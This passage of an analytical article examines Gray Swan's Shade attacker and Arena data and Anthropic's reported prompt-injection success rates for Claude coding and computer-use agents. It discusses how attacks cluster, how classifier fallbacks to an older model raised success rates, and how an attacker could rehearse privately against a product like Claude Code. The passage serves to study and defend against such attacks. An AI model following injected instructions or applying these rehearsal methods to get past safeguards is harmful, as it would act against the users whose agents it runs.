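| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards. It tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards that improved their results. Anthropic warned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models because contestants had attacked that model while creating the benchmark.

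A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported 20%. The model's weaknesses are therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios where several attacks work, and it resists nearly every attack in the others.

Developers may also have trained on similar attacks. After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the full record of attacks on that developer's models, to help make them more robust. A low score on later attacks may therefore mean only that a model resists the methods Arena contestants prefer. Gray Swan has since produced a second version of the benchmark, which its tracker was using by December 2, 2026.

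### What passes from the Arena to Shade

The IPI benchmark replays fixed attacks, while Shade generates new ones. Anthropic reports the two separately. A Claude result labelled "Gray Swan" may come from either test, and percentages from the two are not comparable.

Gray Swan describes two ways in which Arena attacks get into Shade. It says on its page about finding AI failures that techniques from the Arena are "built into Shade's test scenarios", and it said in its funding announcement that Arena records help to train the models behind Shade. Zico Kolter, the chief scientist, gave a reason for this training in *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said that leading models make poor attackers because they often refuse to help, so Gray Swan has to train specialised ones, which requires a lot of data from people who are good at red teaming.

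These statements all come from Gray Swan, but they are consistent, and Anthropic's mention of "human-in-the-loop insights" in Shade fits them. It would be surprising if Gray Swan owned millions of recorded attacks and didn't use them. Outsiders can't tell how much these attacks help Shade. Gray Swan could show this by training one attacker with the Arena data and another without it, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison. It also doesn't say which contests it draws on, or how long a new technique takes to reach customers.

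Gray Swan has not described regularly using Shade's attacks to design Arena scenarios or to set a score for contestants to beat. On the podcast, though, Kolter invited contestants to try to do better than Shade.

It is also unclear whether Shade produces any of the results on the Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tracker's front page credits the Arena as the source of "the attacks we test with" and does not mention Shade. Some of the tests use multi-message jailbreaks, for which either an automated attacker or a recorded human conversation could be useful. Until Gray Swan clarifies this, a tracker score should not count as a Shade result.

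### Whether Shade is better than people

On the same podcast, Kolter said that Shade "is now actually quite a bit better" at breaking models than humans are. He based this on recent experiments and a competition, which he didn't name, between people and Shade.

About a minute later, Fredrikson limited the claim to a fixed amount of time and a specific set of tasks, in which he said Shade could find more breaks. "I don't think we're quite to superhuman levels of red teaming yet," he added. This version is easier to believe, because software can make attempts much faster than a person can type them.

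Gray Swan does not appear to have published the competition's results, so outsiders can't check who the human contestants were, how long they had or whether both sides got the same number of attempts. Beating the average contestant would mean much less than beating the best ones, because a few people find so many of the breaks.

The podcast also discusses the Human Browser Agent Robustness Challenge, in which people attacked both AI agents and human workers doing the same tasks in a web browser. Skilled attackers fooled the humans 60% to 70% of the time, and some of the AI agents were much harder to fool. The contest compared people and AI as victims, but all the attackers were human, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence about automated attacks.

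A larger collection of breaks can be less useful for training a model to resist new attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study of two other automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran both against the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested each version against three kinds of attack it had not seen. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's attacks failed 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on RL-Hammer's failed 11.

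The researchers' explanation is that an automated attacker tends to repeat a working trick in new words, so thousands of breaks may contain only a few ideas. The test was small and used tasks chosen for being hard to defend, although the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four setups. Shade was not part of the study and may produce more varied attacks. But even if it found more breaks than people did in a fixed time, a fair comparison would require counting the different methods each had used, since human totals can also include repeats, such as the 63 nearly identical simulation attacks.

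People may still be better at spotting which methods will work widely. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about jailbreak tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that expert-guided attacks worked across more subjects than others did. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI took this to mean that humans can tell a general pattern from a lucky hit better than a search based on small improvements can. His tests left out attackers that adapt to each refusal, so they are only indirect evidence about Shade. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, people collectively also beat an automated search, but that search was not Shade and is now more than a year old.

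Gray Swan's sales material still promotes human red teaming. In *Test Safety at Scale*, the company promises testing through the Arena that "no internal team or automated tool can replicate". For developers who have already run automated tests, it offers private engagements with the "adversarial creativity that only expert human red teamers can provide". Some of this text may be older than Kolter's claim, and Gray Swan has reason to praise both services because it sells both. Kolter's claim and the sales material are compatible if Shade is faster at finding breaks in a known set of tasks and people are better at inventing new kinds of attack.

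Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community's Discord channel has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested. The relaunched Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and its top performers can get invitations to paid testing work.

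A shortage of skilled people makes an automated attacker more valuable to customers. The shortage could also make Shade harder to improve, if Shade still depends on people to discover the techniques it learns.

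## What Shade has measured in Claude models

Anthropic uses Shade to test how well Claude agents resist indirect prompt injection in 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, for a total of 8,000 in coding and 2,800 in computer use. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeds. These results don't cover jailbreaks or the other weaknesses that Gray Swan says Shade can find.

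### A stronger attacker in September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, gives results for two versions of the coding attacker. Gray Swan trained the newer one for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the newer attacker's results against models with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
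| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes inspect what an agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, though Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. They helped Sonnet 5 much less. With thinking off, the attack success rate fell only from 40.30% to 37.51%. Anthropic says the probes reduce success rates substantially across models, which is fair for the other three models but overstates the effect on Sonnet 5. Perhaps the attacks that work on Sonnet 5 look less like instructions, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

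In July, the older attacker had succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny at the time as calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". His claim was reasonable given the July results, but results from a better-trained attacker on the same 40 scenarios contradicted it.

Anthropic considers the new test a useful stress test that gives the attacker far more help than a real attacker would have. It plans to use the stronger attacker for its main coding benchmark from now on.

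Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it includes. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls it more resistant than Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten, so a similar result on that test would still be poor.

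### How an older model changed the scores

The 56.87% for Fable 5.1 mostly reflects the behavior of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable models run with classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when the hacking classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and Anthropic found that every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the hidden instruction. Dividing 56.87% by 64% suggests that Opus 4.8 followed it in roughly nine in ten of the requests it received.

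The classifier controlled which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, so the results don't show that the model is nearly immune. The attacker may also have had an advantage against Opus 4.8. Gray Swan trained at least the older version of the attacker against earlier Claude models, so its methods may work better on those models than on newer ones.

The older attacker's results show how much the fallback matters. In July, before Anthropic included fallbacks in these tests, that attacker succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts against Mythos 5. In September, it succeeded in 9.70% of attempts against Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, but Opus 4.8 had answered 99% of the requests. The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, with Opus 4.8 answering 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 never fell back to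 another model, and the rate against it was 0.31% in July and 0.30% in September, with seven broken scenarios both times. The attacker itself had therefore probably not improved between the two tests.

A safeguard against one danger had made another worse. When the classifier intervenes, Fable 5.1 customers get answers from Opus 4.8, so including this fallback makes the results more representative of the product but less representative of the new model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

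The fixed attacks in Gray Swan's IPI benchmark did not reveal the large difference that Shade found between the models. On that benchmark, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that fell back to an older model and in four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself, so the two rates were almost the same.

### Why 45 successes broke only 13 scenarios

Anthropic's July results, from the Opus 5 system card, are easier to interpret because they don't include fallbacks. The figures below are for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

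| Model | Successful coding attempts | Coding scenarios broken | Successful computer-use attempts | Computer-use scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |

With probes on, the coding rate fell to 0.18% for Opus 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

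For Opus 5, 0.56% of 8,000 coding attempts is about 45 successes. Suppose every attempt had the same chance of success, 0.56%, and no attempt affected another. The chance that a scenario would withstand all 200 attempts would then be:

(1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 0.325

If successes were spread randomly across the 40 scenarios, Shade would have broken about 27 of them (67.5%) at least once. It broke 13, with an average of about 3.5 successes each. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the successes must cluster.

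Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern more strongly. Its attack success rate of 7.03% comes to about 562 successes, enough to break all 40 scenarios if each were equally easy to break, but no attack succeeded in 17 of them.

The average rate of 0.56% is therefore a poor guide to any particular task, because Opus 5 was weaker than it suggests in some scenarios and stronger in others. The 27 scenarios that Shade did not break are not necessarily safe either. If attempts are independent, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, so Shade might have broken some of these scenarios with another few hundred attempts.

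The computer-use result for Opus 5 depends on a single scenario, which produced all of Shade's roughly 15 successes. Shade succeeded in 7.5% of its attempts there. Without that scenario, the overall success rate would have been 0%, and with a second one like it, the rate would have nearly doubled to about 1%.

This test provides a sample of only 14 tasks, despite its 2,800 attempts, for estimating what share of computer tasks Shade could break within 200 attempts. If those 14 were selected at random, one break would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. They probably weren't, because people who write security tests tend to choose tasks where an attack could do harm.

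Small differences between models call for the same caution. In September, Shade's computer-use attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, and Anthropic treats the two results as indistinguishable. The July comparison with Opus 4.8 is much firmer, because about 200 attacks succeeded against that model across seven scenarios.

### Whether the test favours the attacker

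In the July coding test, Shade had trained against earlier models, so the 0.56% result may understate what an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself could do. This is less of a concern in the computer-use test, where the attacker optimised directly against the test cases.

Anthropic replies that the tests favor the attacker in other ways. Shade trains on the same scenarios it later attacks, so it has information about the task and the environment in advance. It also gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

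The first point is strong for a company's private agent. Someone who hides an instruction in a supplier's invoice can't see which tools the accounts department has connected or what its agent has been told to do. The point is weaker for a popular product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which an attacker can install and study. Practising on their own copy wouldn't alert the eventual victim, so the attacker could make most of the 200 attempts in private.

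Nobody can calculate the net effect of these advantages and disadvantages. The July coding rate could be too low because the attacker had trained on other models, or too high because the attacker knew the scenarios. The rate is better for comparing models under the same conditions than for forecasting how often criminals will succeed.

### From Opus 4.5 to the present

Comparing models is risky when the figures come from different system cards. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reportedly withstood every Shade attack in computer use with extended thinking. According to a summary by the website Superalign, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the next version, Opus 4.6, in computer use. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The summary also reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding.

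The two 200-attempt figures, 78.6% and 57.1%, look like scenario counts expressed as percentages, because they match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If so, the corresponding figure for Opus 5 in July is "1 of 14", and the 17.8% corresponds to Opus 5's 0.54%.

*Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results from April 2026. Shade's coding attacks never succeeded when the model used extended thinking, and its computer-use attacks had a success rate of 0.43%. Anthropic later placed Mythos 5 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on both kinds of test.

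Within a year, the coding results went from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 0.56% for Opus 5 in July and 90.93% for Opus 5 in September. The last two figures come from the same model, so the increase between them doesn't show that Claude became less resistant. It reflects mainly a stronger attacker, along with the new fallback arrangement. The difference between the first two is harder to explain, because a change in either the model or the attacker could account for it.

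Gray Swan also found a mistake in the results for the Claude 5 models. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a new default turned it on unless the tester turned it off. The July figure for Opus 5 in computer use "without thinking" was 0.39%, with one scenario broken. In September, with the setting corrected, it was 3.57%, with four broken. The fallback may account for some of the increase, but the mislabelling had made Opus 5 without thinking look safer than it probably was.

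Thinking does not always reduce attack success, either. With thinking on, the stronger coding attacker's success rate fell from 40.30% to 19.47% against Sonnet 5 but rose from 84.94% to 90.93% against Opus 5. A buyer deciding whether to turn thinking on would need results for the specific model and type of task.

It is therefore safest to compare models within the same table, and to check whether another model answered for any of them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough detail for readers to see these problems. When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures for an earlier generation of models, only Anthropic had published success rates for repeated attempts and results with safeguards both on and off.

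### Figures that come from other tests

Three widely quoted percentages for Opus 4.5 (4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for 100) come from a Gray Swan benchmark, as The Decoder reported. A VentureBeat article wrongly attributed them to Shade. According to a description reproduced by Willison, the original chart includes Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 alongside the Claude models, whereas Anthropic's Shade tables compare only Claude models and use 200 attempts. The Opus 4.5 system card also lists Gray Swan's ART benchmark for tool use under a separate heading from the adaptive attacks on coding and computer use.

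The figures belong to ART, so the 63.0% means that at least one of 100 recorded attacks would probably work.

Readers could also mistake Anthropic's browser test for a Shade result, because it appears directly after the Shade tables. The test used attacks that professional red teamers had first developed against Opus 4.7. In September, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. None succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios when auto mode was on, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

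A perfect score on fixed scenarios can be misleading. Trajectory Labs, which is unrelated to Gray Swan, recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios. The security researcher wunderwuzzi then defeated it, as described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

### Success rates and the cost of an attack

FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead measures how much it costs to develop a jailbreak that works reliably. Its results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's Shade results because its tests concern jailbreaks, but measuring cost would be useful for Shade too.

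At a success rate of 0.56%, an attacker needs about 180 attempts on average for each success, and at 90.93% just over one. But the number of attempts needed varies widely between scenarios because successes cluster.

The larger unknown is what resources it took to train the attacker, which can't be inferred from the published success rates. Once trained, the stronger version of Shade could break Opus 5 almost every time, so each further attack took little effort. Many criminals could do the same if the extra training took an afternoon on rented computers, but far fewer could if it took months of specialist work and Gray Swan's private collection of attacks.
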